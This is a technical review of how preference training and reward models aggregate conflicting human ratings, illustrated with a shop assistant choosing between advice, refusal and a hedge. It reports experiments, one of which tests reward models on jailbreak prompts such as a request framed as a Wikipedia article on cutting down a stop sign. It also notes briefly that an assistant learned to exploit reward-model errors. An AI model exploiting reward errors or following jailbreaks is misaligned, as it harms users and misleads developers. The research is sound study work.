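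Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are by drawing two responses to each prompt from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two fairly small open models, and comparing the responses' probabilities. One response was often far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word or word fragment, which makes a long response much less probable than a short one. For the shop, the gap between two individual responses matters less than how often the starting model hedges at all, which the experiment didn't measure. A hedged response can be worded in countless ways, so hedging may be common even if each wording is improbable.

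If the starting model rarely writes the middle response, the assistant may rarely write it even when it scores highest, and it may not score highest. Suppose the starting model writes P and L 49% of the time each and M and D 1% each. With the scores from the pool of four responses, M leads P by 0.22 points, but at β = 1 the assistant would still write M in under 2% of replies. Weakening the penalty raises that share to 15% at β = 0.1 and 62% at β = 0.05. But if the developer draws the responses for raters from this same starting model, D comes up too rarely to help M. The frequency-weighted Borda scores are then 0.55 for P and 0.51 for M, and weakening the penalty only makes P more common.

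Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the assistant's probabilities become proportional to e^r and no longer depend on the starting model. On its own, this term sometimes produced unnatural text, so they applied it only to responses that are reasonably likely under the starting model. On Llama-2-7B with β at 1, a measure of the mismatch between the assistant's choices and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 (0 is a perfect match). Matching the raters' proportions is sensible for a question like which drink to suggest, but for the shop it would mean answering some cooking questions and refusing others, even though whoever wrote the instruction presumably meant one thing.

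### How far the result can fall short

Economists who study voting use the term *distortion* for the utility a rule can lose by using only people's choices. Gölz and colleagues adapt it to AI training. They divide the highest average utility any assistant could achieve by the average utility the trained assistant achieves, and look for the worst case. In the shop's example with *h* at 0.9, the ratio for an assistant that always gives P is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

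They assume noisy raters of the kind described above, with decisiveness *s*, and prove that if each rater judges only one pair, no training method can guarantee a ratio below

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. This limit is 1.08 at *s* = 1, 2.5 at *s* = 5 and 5 at *s* = 10. Nearly random choices therefore lose almost nothing, given enough of them, while decisive choices can hide a great deal.

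The proof relies on a small camp with strong preferences. Take *s* = 5 and suppose about 20% of raters value one response at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The small camp almost always votes for its favorite, and the large camp leans weakly against it. Each vote counts equally however strongly the rater feels, and in this example the two camps' votes balance, so every pair of responses splits 50/50. The small camp's favorite has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but it can't be identified from the votes.

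Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for Borda count, and so for standard training with no penalty, is at most the square of this limit, or 1.2, 6.4 and 25 at the same three values of *s*. *Nash learning from human feedback* instead searches for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes, and its worst case equals the limit. It is the safest method by this standard, but it can still choose a worse response than Borda count does. With *s* at 5 and *h* at 0.7, P beats M by 50.2% to 49.8% and beats L by more, so Nash learning would always choose P, with an average utility of 0.6, while Borda count would choose M, with 0.7. When raters are fully decisive, Nash learning chooses P whether or not D is in the pool, for the same reason that majority labels do.

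The penalty for moving away from the starting model can make standard training much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which raters nearly always compare responses *a* and *b* with a third response, *c*, rather than with each other. Most raters love *c* and place a small value on *a*, while a tiny minority loves *b*. Because *b* wins against *c* slightly more often than *a* does, *b* gets a higher score than *a*. The starting model almost never writes *c*, and the penalty keeps *c* rare, so the trained assistant writes *b*, which is nearly worthless to almost everyone. In such cases the loss grows exponentially with *s*.

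Later work makes this result less alarming. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to the mismatch between the responses raters compare and those the starting model writes. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps extreme rewards comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. When they differ, the loss grows with the size of the mismatch but stays moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Developers should therefore be able to avoid the largest losses by having raters compare the starting model's own responses. Reusing a public dataset of other models' responses risks a larger loss, particularly if those models hedge much more or much less than the developer's own.

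These guarantees compare the assistant with the best single policy for all users. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) consider assistants that can respond differently to different groups in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In their simplest example, there are two possible responses and two equally common types of user, and each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other type's at 0. A policy that treats both types the same can average at most 0.5, but an assistant that can tell them apart can average 1. They give a method for learning such a policy from one comparison per user, even when the groups overlap. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the penalty allows, the loss for that group approaches zero.

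For the shop, it would help to group operators rather than raters, because knowing that a rater reads instructions literally doesn't show what this owner meant. Another line in the shop's instructions that mentions recipes might. An assistant that could use such clues would give P to customers of shops that welcome cooking questions and L to customers of shops that don't, so it wouldn't need M. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that dividing people into groups can't improve on the worst-case limit if the visible context contains no information about their preferences.

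## Experiments on reward models trained on split labels

Reward models trained on real ratings only partly match the theoretical prediction that averaged labels keep the scores of two divisive responses close together and majority labels push them far apart.

### Score gaps on agreed and contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested this with the individual ratings they had published from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they trained two versions of a Bradley-Terry reward model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They trained one on majority labels and the other on all labels, with each rater's choice as a separate example, which is nearly the same as using averaged labels. They then gave the models about 500 new pairs of responses from each dataset and recorded how strongly each model favored the response it scored higher. The table gives this as the predicted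 probability that a rater would prefer that response, so no figure can be below 50%.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed (no rater rejected the majority's choice) | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Mostly rated as ties | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
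| Strongly contested (significant preferences on both sides) | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

An accurate prediction would be close to 100% for an agreed pair. A contested MultiPref pair had four raters, and neither response can win more than three votes, so an accurate prediction would be 75% or less. The model trained on all of MultiPref's labels predicted 67% for agreed pairs and 66% for contested ones. On HelpSteer2, the gaps were only three or four percentage points smaller for contested pairs than for agreed ones.

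Training on all the labels corrected the model's overall confidence. On MultiPref, the version trained on majority labels was 76.2% confident on average, but its choices matched only 66.3% of raters' labels. The version trained on all labels was 64.7% confident on average and matched 64.8%. It learned how often raters disagree in general, but not which pairs they disagree about.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small gap predicts that raters will disagree. They used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The single-score models got between 0.44 and 0.49, whichever labels they were trained on. This is slightly worse than chance, but each test set had only about 70 strongly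 contested pairs, so the shortfall could easily be luck.

The gaps were smaller when most raters had called a pair a tie, so single scores carry some information about whether two responses are similar. But even a perfect Bradley-Terry model could not distinguish a tie from an even split, because it would have to give the two responses equal scores in both cases.

Averaging still has practical benefits. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compared small Llama models trained on MultiPref. On a separate benchmark of human preferences, the averaged-label model was right on 59.3% of pairs and the majority-label model on 57.1%. Their Brier scores, which average the squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), were 0.236 and 0.295. The majority-label model scored worse than a model that always answered 50%, which would score 0.25. An assistant trained against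 the majority-label model also deteriorated quickly, because it learned to exploit the model's errors.

### Why averaging helped less than theory suggests

No experiment has established why averaged labels leave contested pairs with such wide gaps, so the explanations here are conjectures. One is that a reward model learns general features rather than a separate score for each response. Suppose raters prefer the longer response 65% of the time. A model can fit this by scoring every long response about 0.6 points above every short one. That gap would be right on average, but it would be the same whether a pair's raters were unanimous or divided. Contested pairs might get wider gaps than other pairs because they often differ visibly in length or format, the most common causes of disagreement in Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy. In the shop's case, the model would probably score L according to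 how raters usually react to refusals.

Small panels may also hide where raters really disagree. If 60% of all possible raters prefer P to L, a panel of four will still be unanimous about 16% of the time. If 90% prefer P, at least one of the four will dissent about 34% of the time. If each pair appears only once in training, with four votes, the model gets a noisy signal of which pairs are contested.

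A third possibility is that the text of a response gives few clues about whether people will disagree over it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) found this in a study of sexism in Arabic comments. Models trained on the spread of raters' labels ranked contested comments slightly above unanimous ones, but their AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.08 higher than a simple word-count method's. They also matched raters better on contested comments but worse on unanimous ones. By contrast, *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on the full spread of labels track human disagreement. The task is easier for classifiers in one respect, because they can predict a 60–40 split for one item directly, while a single-score reward model can express it only through the gap between two scores.

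Testing a reward model on its training pairs would help separate these explanations. If the model reproduced the splits there but not on new pairs, the main difficulty would be generalizing. If it failed on both, the single score would be a more likely cause. Collecting 20 or more votes per pair would show how much of the problem comes from small panels.

Developers with only one label per pair have nothing to average. For this situation, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose having an AI model simulate a group of raters. They asked Llama-3-70B for ten judgments on each training pair and converted them into a margin *m*, which is 1 when the ten are unanimous and 0 when they divide evenly. The loss for each pair became

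−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − m),

where the winner is the response the human rater chose. A larger margin pushes the scores further apart. If the simulated raters split 6 to 4 over L and P, *m* is 0.2, and the model gets much less of a push than it would from a unanimous vote. But the formula uses only the size of the simulated majority, not its direction. Ten simulated votes for L would therefore strengthen a human rater's single vote for P.

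The researchers tested the method on 150 pairs of responses. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, so the human figures are guesses about public preference. On prompts with several right answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626, but this result is based on 106 pairs, so the gain could be due to chance. On prompts with one right answer, the correlation barely changed, at about 0.80.

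### Predicting a spread of judgments

A *distributional reward model* predicts a spread of judgments for each response instead of one score. In principle it can represent P as a response that some raters love and others reject, and M as one that everybody finds tolerable. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed two versions in 2023. The first describes each response by a normal curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. When a rater prefers response *a* to response *b*, the loss is

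−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below *z*. A wide spread for either response moves the predicted probability toward 50%, so the model can account for a split without giving the two responses equal means.

The second version is categorical. It divides the range of possible values into evenly spaced levels and predicts a probability for each. Its loss is

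−log Σ p(i|a) · p(j|b) · w(i, j), summed over all levels *i* and *j*,

where w is 1 if level *i* is higher than level *j*, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Unlike a Bradley-Terry model, this one can fit the shop's votes exactly. Suppose it gives P a 60% chance of being worth 1 and a 40% chance of being worth 0, gives L the reverse, and places M at 0.5 with certainty. P then beats M 60% of the time, and M beats L 60% of the time. P beats L outright with probability 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48, and counting half the ties brings the total to 60%.

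The researchers first tried distributional models on an artificial problem. Each option was a number from 0 to 1, and its value depended on a hidden coin toss only if the number was 0.8 or higher. The models learned wide spreads for the options whose value depended on the coin toss.

Zhang and colleagues trained the mean-and-variance version on all labels from two sets of real preference data, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and its accuracy was little better than chance. The original loss ignores ties and treats slight and significant preferences alike, so they assigned each kind of label to a range of the difference between two responses' values. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 is a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. They then trained the model to match the share of raters who gave each label.

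The original loss also assumes that a rater's opinions of the two responses are independent, although someone who finds them similar will probably rate them similarly. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the difference a variance of

σ(a)² + σ(b)² − 2ρ·σ(a)·σ(b),

where the correlation ρ increases with the share of raters who called the pair a tie.

With these changes, the model can distinguish indifference from conflict among raters. Suppose the average difference between L and P is zero. If the difference's standard deviation is 0.3, the model predicts that about 90% of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call a tie, while 23% will significantly prefer L and another 23% will significantly prefer P.

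| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, original loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, revised loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Categorical, from raters' 1–5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

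The new models were about as accurate as the single-score models and modestly better at detecting disagreement. Suppose a developer uses the best of them to find strongly contested pairs, which make up 15% of HelpSteer2. If the warning scores are roughly normally distributed, a threshold that catches half of those pairs will also flag about 29% of the rest, and more than three in four flagged pairs will be false alarms. The revised model differs from the original in both its treatment of ties and its correlation term, so comparing them doesn't show which change mattered more.

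Zhang and colleagues then used the categorical model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests, for prompts likely to divide people. The model scored responses from five leading assistants, and the researchers read the 50 prompts it marked as most divisive. Twenty-one involved a disagreement over whether to comply or refuse, and eight were underspecified. These are the kinds of prompt that the shop's instruction would create. But the researchers didn't read a comparison sample of ordinary prompts, so it's hard to say how much the model narrowed the search.

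### Mixing two rating criteria

The best-known result for distributional models comes from an experiment in which the researchers knew exactly what the hidden context was. Anthropic had collected one set of comparisons by asking raters which response was more helpful and honest, and another by asking which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set and on the two combined, without indicating which criterion each rater had used. They then calculated the *explained variance*,

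r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

An r² of 1 would mean that the responses alone account for all the differences in value. With the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the combined data. The categorical model gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on the combined data in both models showed that something unrecorded was affecting the raters. But a developer couldn't tell this from a single r², since 0.53 was both the mean-and-variance model's result for the combined data and the categorical model's result for harmlessness alone.

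The researchers next tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick an assistant into helping with something harmful. One prompt asks for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. Each test paired a safe response with a harmful one. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher in 25.1% of cases, probably because that response was more helpful in a narrow sense.

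A harmful but helpful response should have a wide spread, because raters using one criterion would like it and raters using the other would not. The researchers therefore scored each response by the 1st percentile of its predicted spread.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
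| Mean and variance, scored by the 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by the 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The reduction from 25% to 13% came from the scoring rule. When scored by their means, the distributional models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data did better still, at 3.7%, but judged helpfulness no better than chance.

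Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the same method could help when raters interpret their instructions differently and nobody records how. The shop's literal and purposive raters fit that description. Their split may be harder to detect than the one in Anthropic's data, where raters worked under two explicit criteria and each criterion accounted for half of the data. Instructions whose words and purpose conflict might make up only a small fraction of an ordinary dataset.

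### Low quantiles and the middle response

Quantile scoring favors M in the shop example. If each camp again values its preferred response at 1 and the other camp's at 0, P has a mean of 0.6 and L has a mean of 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.49. Suppose both camps value M at about *h*, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table shows how a mean-and-variance model would score each response.

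| Response | Mean | 1% quantile | 30% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.60 | −0.54 | 0.34 |
| L | 0.40 | −0.74 | 0.14 |
| M, if *h* is 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| M, if *h* is 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

At the 1% quantile, M beats P even if both camps find M poor, whereas at the 30% quantile M wins only if it is good. The developer's choice of quantile therefore partly determines whether the assistant commits to a reading, and the developer can't tell from the ratings which quantile is right.

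Scoring responses by a very low quantile can favor bland ones. If both camps value the clumsy response D at about 0.1, its 1% quantile will be higher than P's. This caution was useful in the jailbreak experiment because a harmful response could do serious damage. Unwanted advice about rice does the shop much less harm, so a developer has less reason to avoid it if that leaves most customers worse off.

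Quantile scoring has an advantage over the rule that protects the worst-off camp, which chooses M even when only one rater in a thousand reads the instruction literally. The 1% quantile ignores a camp that small and chooses P, unless M is nearly as good.

### What comparisons alone cannot reveal

The shop's table relies on how much raters value each response, which a model can't learn from comparisons alone. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves part of this for mean-and-variance models. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted votes unchanged, so the absolute size of a spread has no meaning. Adding a constant to all the means also leaves the votes unchanged.

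Comparisons can also mislead a model about which response is divisive. The categorical model fitted the shop's three 60–40 votes by giving P and L equally wide spreads. It could fit them just as well by leaving P as it was, keeping M at 0.5, and giving L a 60% chance of being worth 0.4 and a 40% chance of being worth 0.6. P would then look divisive and L nearly uncontroversial. The reverse fits too. M has the highest 1% quantile in both cases, but the order of P and L changes. If the assistant rarely writes M, the fit that makes P look divisive would steer it toward refusing, and the fit that makes L look divisive would steer it toward giving the cooking advice, although the raters' votes were the same.

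Some training losses even favor these lopsided explanations. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a categorical model that gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale. It argues that such a model can capture disagreement among raters because its predictions can have several peaks. But its loss gives no credit when two responses get the same rating. In the true account of the shop's raters, independent draws for P and L would match 48% of the time. The lopsided explanations produce no ties, so they fit the votes better under this loss. The benchmark results show that the model is accurate at picking the better response, but not that it describes the raters correctly.

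Asking raters to rank three or more responses would provide some of the missing information. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot identify the mix of rater types, while longer rankings can. For example, the shop's votes fit equally well with the two familiar camps, with 60% ranking P, M, L and 40% ranking L, M, P, or with the four groups in the table below.

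| Share of raters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40% | P, M, L |
| 20% | M, P, L |
| 20% | L, P, M |
| 20% | L, M, P |

Each pair still splits 60–40 in the same direction, but a fifth of these raters think M is the best response and another fifth think it is the worst. M is therefore a safe compromise for the two camps but not for the four groups. A developer can't tell from separate votes on pairs which population is doing the rating.

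A developer could also ask raters about each response on its own. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* proves that two coarse questions are enough for a mean-and-variance model, such as whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If these correspond to thresholds τ₁ and τ₂ on the value scale, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard normal curve that match the share of raters saying yes to each, then

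σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.75. If 90% of raters find M acceptable and 40% find it good, the formulas give a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The method works less well for P. If 65% find P acceptable and 55% find it good, the formulas give a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 1.93, although P's real average is close to 0.6 and no rater values it above 1. The estimates are wrong because the raters' values for P form two clusters rather than a single normal curve.

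In the paper's experiments, models with the extra labels did much better on RewardBench, a standard test. After training on MultiPref, the version that used an inexpensive DeepSeek model as judge was right on 80.4% of the pairs, compared with 71.7% for a Bradley-Terry model and 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without the extra labels. On the benchmark of human preferences, however, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the Bradley-Terry model's 59.3%.

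The extra labels came from an AI judge or another reward model, not from the raters. The researchers obtained one score per response and checked whether it passed each threshold. Part of the gain may therefore come from the information these scores add about response quality. Training a Bradley-Terry model on the same labels would have tested this, but none of the paper's four main approaches does so.

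### Spreads with more than one peak

A normal curve has a single peak, so it describes a split badly. Raters value P at either 1 or 0, but a normal curve with the same mean is highest at 0.6, a value that no rater holds. Categorical models avoid this problem but depend on the levels the developer chose. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more flexible method adapted from image generators. The model starts with random noise and removes it in steps, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and response, to produce a reward. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 possible rewards, which can cluster around any number of peaks.

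The researchers trained one version of the diffusion model on 569,000 responses scored for qualities like helpfulness and correctness, then compared its predictions with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. The predicted helpfulness ratings would have to shift by an average of 0.80 points on a five-point scale to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 points for a baseline that predicted the same overall spread of ratings for every response. On correctness, the diffusion model was also closer by this measure, but the baseline was slightly closer by two others.

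The diffusion model's predictions had several peaks more often when human raters disagreed. For helpfulness, this was true of 37.6% of responses whose ratings were within one point of each other, 55.5% of those whose ratings were further apart, and 63.2% of those that got both low and high ratings. Several peaks are still a fairly weak warning sign of disagreement. About 43% of all responses had ratings at least two points apart, and the share rises only to about 53% among responses whose predictions had several peaks.

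None of the baselines in that comparison fitted a separate normal curve to each response. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned something about individual responses, but it doesn't show that allowing several peaks improved its predictions. Wang and colleagues present one example with several clear peaks, but only as an illustration.

Their second version, which learns from comparisons, might misjudge a compromise. The researchers had no real scores, so they gave the preferred response in each pair a fixed high target and the other a fixed low one. In the shop's votes, P would get the high target 60% of the time and L 40%. M would win 40% of its comparisons with P and 60% of those with L, so it would get each target half the time. On its own, this part of the training would make M look at least as divisive as P or L, even if every rater thought it fairly good. The full loss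 also includes a Bradley-Terry term, which may reduce the problem.

A wide spread can also come from the model's own uncertainty. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions with the most uncertain rewards, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by 6.2 percentage points. People can't legitimately disagree about the answer to such a problem, so the spread there probably reflected gaps in the model's knowledge. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed their spreads to represent only hidden context, but if a model is trained on limited data, its spreads will reflect both hidden context and gaps in knowledge. A developer who sees a wide spread for the rice advice may need to collect more data or ask the shop what it meant.

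### Choosing what to do with a predicted split

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts that 60% of raters will strongly prefer P and 40% will strongly prefer L. Scoring by the mean would still favor P over L, and scoring by a low quantile would favor M. Wang and colleagues, for instance, subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from the mean when choosing among several responses. This raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point on the benchmarks they used. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* also found that lower quantiles selected better responses, but the judge was another single-score reward model. Neither test shows how the people on each side of a disagreement would feel about the result.

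*Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests removing responses from training when AI judges disagree too much about them. The judges rate a group of responses to the same prompt, and the assistant learns to produce the ones that score above the group's average. If the ratings of a response are too far apart, the method replaces that response's reward with the average reward of the remaining responses, so the response no longer affects training.

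That is neutral between the literal and purposive readings, but not about the middle response. Suppose a literal judge and a purposive judge each rate the shop's four responses from 1 to 5.

| Response | Literal judge | Purposive judge | Effect with average ratings | Effect after dropping contested responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 5 | Slightly encouraged | None |
| L | 5 | 1 | Slightly encouraged | None |
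| M | 3 | 3 | Slightly encouraged | Encouraged |
| D | 2 | 2 | Discouraged | Discouraged |

With average ratings, P, L and M each score 3, slightly above the group's average of 2.75. Once the method drops P and L as contested, only M and D remain, and training pushes the assistant toward M. If the assistant had written only versions of P and L, the method would drop every response and training would not change the assistant's behavior. A developer who wanted the assistant to follow the shop's actual wishes could instead respond to a predicted split by asking the owner, whose answer would apply to every later question about cooking.

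## How trained assistants behave when an instruction has two readings

The reward model is only one influence on what an assistant writes. Before preference training, the assistant has already learned to predict large amounts of text (pretraining) and usually to imitate example responses (supervised fine-tuning). Developers may also tell it how to handle unclear requests. If an assistant commits to one reading of the shop's instruction, any of these influences could be responsible. Experiments that compare one model before and after a training stage can partly separate them, but tests of finished assistants can't. Both kinds of study usually keep the method of combining raters' labels fixed, so they give only indirect evidence about its effects.

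### Loss of variety during training

Researchers often look for signs of commitment by giving a model the same prompt many times and measuring how much its answers vary. This measure is imperfect because low variation shows that the assistant has settled on one kind of response, but not which kind. An assistant that always gave the shop's customers P would show no variation, and neither would one that always gave the hedged version of M.

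*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) sampled ten answers to each of a set of factual questions and counted how often all ten meant the same thing.

| Model | Stage | Questions with only one distinct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Pretrained | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Finished | 28.5% |
| Zephyr | Pretrained | 0.0% |
| Zephyr | After supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% |
| Zephyr | After direct preference optimization | 4.0% |
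| Tulu 3 | Finished | 0.5% |

The Zephyr figures are the most informative because they separate the training stages, and most of the increase came with preference training. Combining conflicting human ratings can't have caused it, since Zephyr's preference data came from an AI model. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the training recipe, as Tulu 3's answers stayed varied after preference training. It depends on the measure too. In Liu's largest test, 40% of questions had only one distinct answer when answers were compared by shared word pairs, and 79% when they were compared by a numerical representation of meaning.

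*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) traces the loss of variety to an earlier stage of training. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from four models in the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. After supervised fine-tuning, average similarity was already above 0.7 for most prompts. Preference training and a further round of reinforcement learning raised it only modestly, and largely the same prompts had the most uniform responses at every stage.

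These results conflict less than they seem to. Liu's measure counts a question only when all ten answers match, so it can stay near zero even as answers become more alike. Fortier and colleagues' measure detects that gradual change, but it may also count responses as similar because they share a topic. Both studies tested Tulu 3 and found that preference training had little effect.

In a second experiment, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained Llama model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the topics they later tested. For most of those topics, the model still used one image more than any other. The researchers then added a single example that compared time to a sandwich, but the model didn't adopt it, and 48% of its metaphors about time used a river instead. The model adopted implausible metaphors like this one only when the training data included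 five to seven copies. By contrast, one added example of the model's most common image for a topic raised that image's share to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. Even without fine-tuning, the pretrained model used the river 87% of the time when the researchers began its reply with "Sure! Happy to help."

These results suggest that much of the sameness comes from pretraining, at least for metaphors. But pretraining text now includes a lot of writing by earlier chatbots, so a habit that raters once rewarded could enter a new model before anyone rates its responses. Fortier and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the other pretrained models to converge. If the shop's assistant had been pretrained on thousands of polite refusals, it might favor L from the start, and a few examples of hedged replies might not change that.

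Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models' outputs vary more than the data they are meant to match, and that further fine-tuning can correct either too much variety or too little. It also describes a bias in preference data. Annotators tend to favor responses that are already likely under a pretrained model, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Because raters share this tendency, no method of combining their labels, such as a majority vote or an average, would remove it, and neither would collecting more labels. Optimizing for the highest reward then narrows the output further, as *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

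### The Artificial Hivemind

Trained assistants from different companies also give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them, the same 100 that Fortier and colleagues later used. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among a single model's 50 responses to a request was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses paired at random. Responses from two different models to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the results formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

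Jiang and colleagues' results don't show how models treat ambiguous instructions, because the researchers rewrote ambiguous requests for clarity before the test. A request for a metaphor has many good answers but one clear meaning, unlike the shop's instruction, which has two possible meanings, each with its own good answer. The researchers list pretraining data, preference training, memorization and contamination with other models' output as possible causes of the pattern they found. One company's way of combining labels is unlikely to explain a pattern that extends across companies, but companies that rely on the same public datasets or AI judges could inherit the same distortions.

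Jiang and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores match people's opinions. They had 25 people rate each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compare each of 500 pairs. They checked these judgments against scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. The scores correlated substantially less with people's average ratings on the responses that people disagreed about most, and also on responses of similar quality. The researchers attribute this to training methods that assume everyone shares one idea of quality.

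Some of that drop would occur even with a perfect judge. When ratings spread evenly from 1 to 5, the average of 25 of them has a standard error of about 0.28 points, and the averages for such contested responses tend to lie close to 3. If the true averages also have a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, a judge that gave each response its true average would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with the measured averages. The most contested group was also small, at 15 responses. The finding agrees with Zhang and colleagues' evidence that reward models can't distinguish contested pairs from agreed ones, but it adds less to that evidence than the size of the drop suggests.

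### How often assistants commit, hedge or ask

Tests with ambiguous questions come closer to the shop's problem. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) gave ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba 575 ambiguous questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. Most of the models correctly said yes in 60% to 80% of cases when asked whether a question was ambiguous, but when told to answer the questions, the models nearly always did so. They asked clarifying questions in at most about 5% of responses, with Anthropic's models asking the most, and asked even fewer when the prompt included relevant Wikipedia passages.

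The gap between recognizing ambiguity and acting on it is probably smaller than these figures imply. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at recognizing ambiguity came from a tendency to say yes. The prompts told the models to answer, which may have discouraged them from asking for clarification. A reply that listed every actress who had played Annie would also count as an answer, even though it didn't commit to one reading. Su and Cardie suggest that training teaches models to hide their doubts by rewarding answers that raters find helpful, but they didn't compare models before and after that training.

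*It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025) tracked hedging separately. It tested five models in five languages on 227 ambiguous cases, such as one in which the user hears about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asks, "Why can it fly?" A response counted as correct if it asked for clarification, expressed doubt about which object the user meant, or explained both possible objects. Nearly all the incorrect responses were therefore commitments to a single reading. By this measure, GPT-4o committed in about 19% of the English cases, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini committed in more than 87% of cases in every language.

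A change in the prompt could have as large an effect as a change of model. When the researchers added "Respond in simple language" to the prompt, the share of GPT-4o's responses that expressed doubt fell from 35% to under 2%, averaged over the five languages. The reward model and training stayed the same. The kitchenware shop might unintentionally remove hedged responses if it told its assistant to keep replies short and simple. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer assistants may behave differently.

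Rarely asking for clarification isn't necessarily a fault. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) finds that people following instructions seldom ask about ambiguous wording, often because the ambiguity makes no difference to the task. In one of its examples, a language model did ask which object "the previous one" meant. In some settings, though, people ask more often than models. In the English lessons studied in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), about 3.8% of the teachers' messages were clarifying questions, compared with 0.6% of the messages GPT-3.5 wrote in their place.

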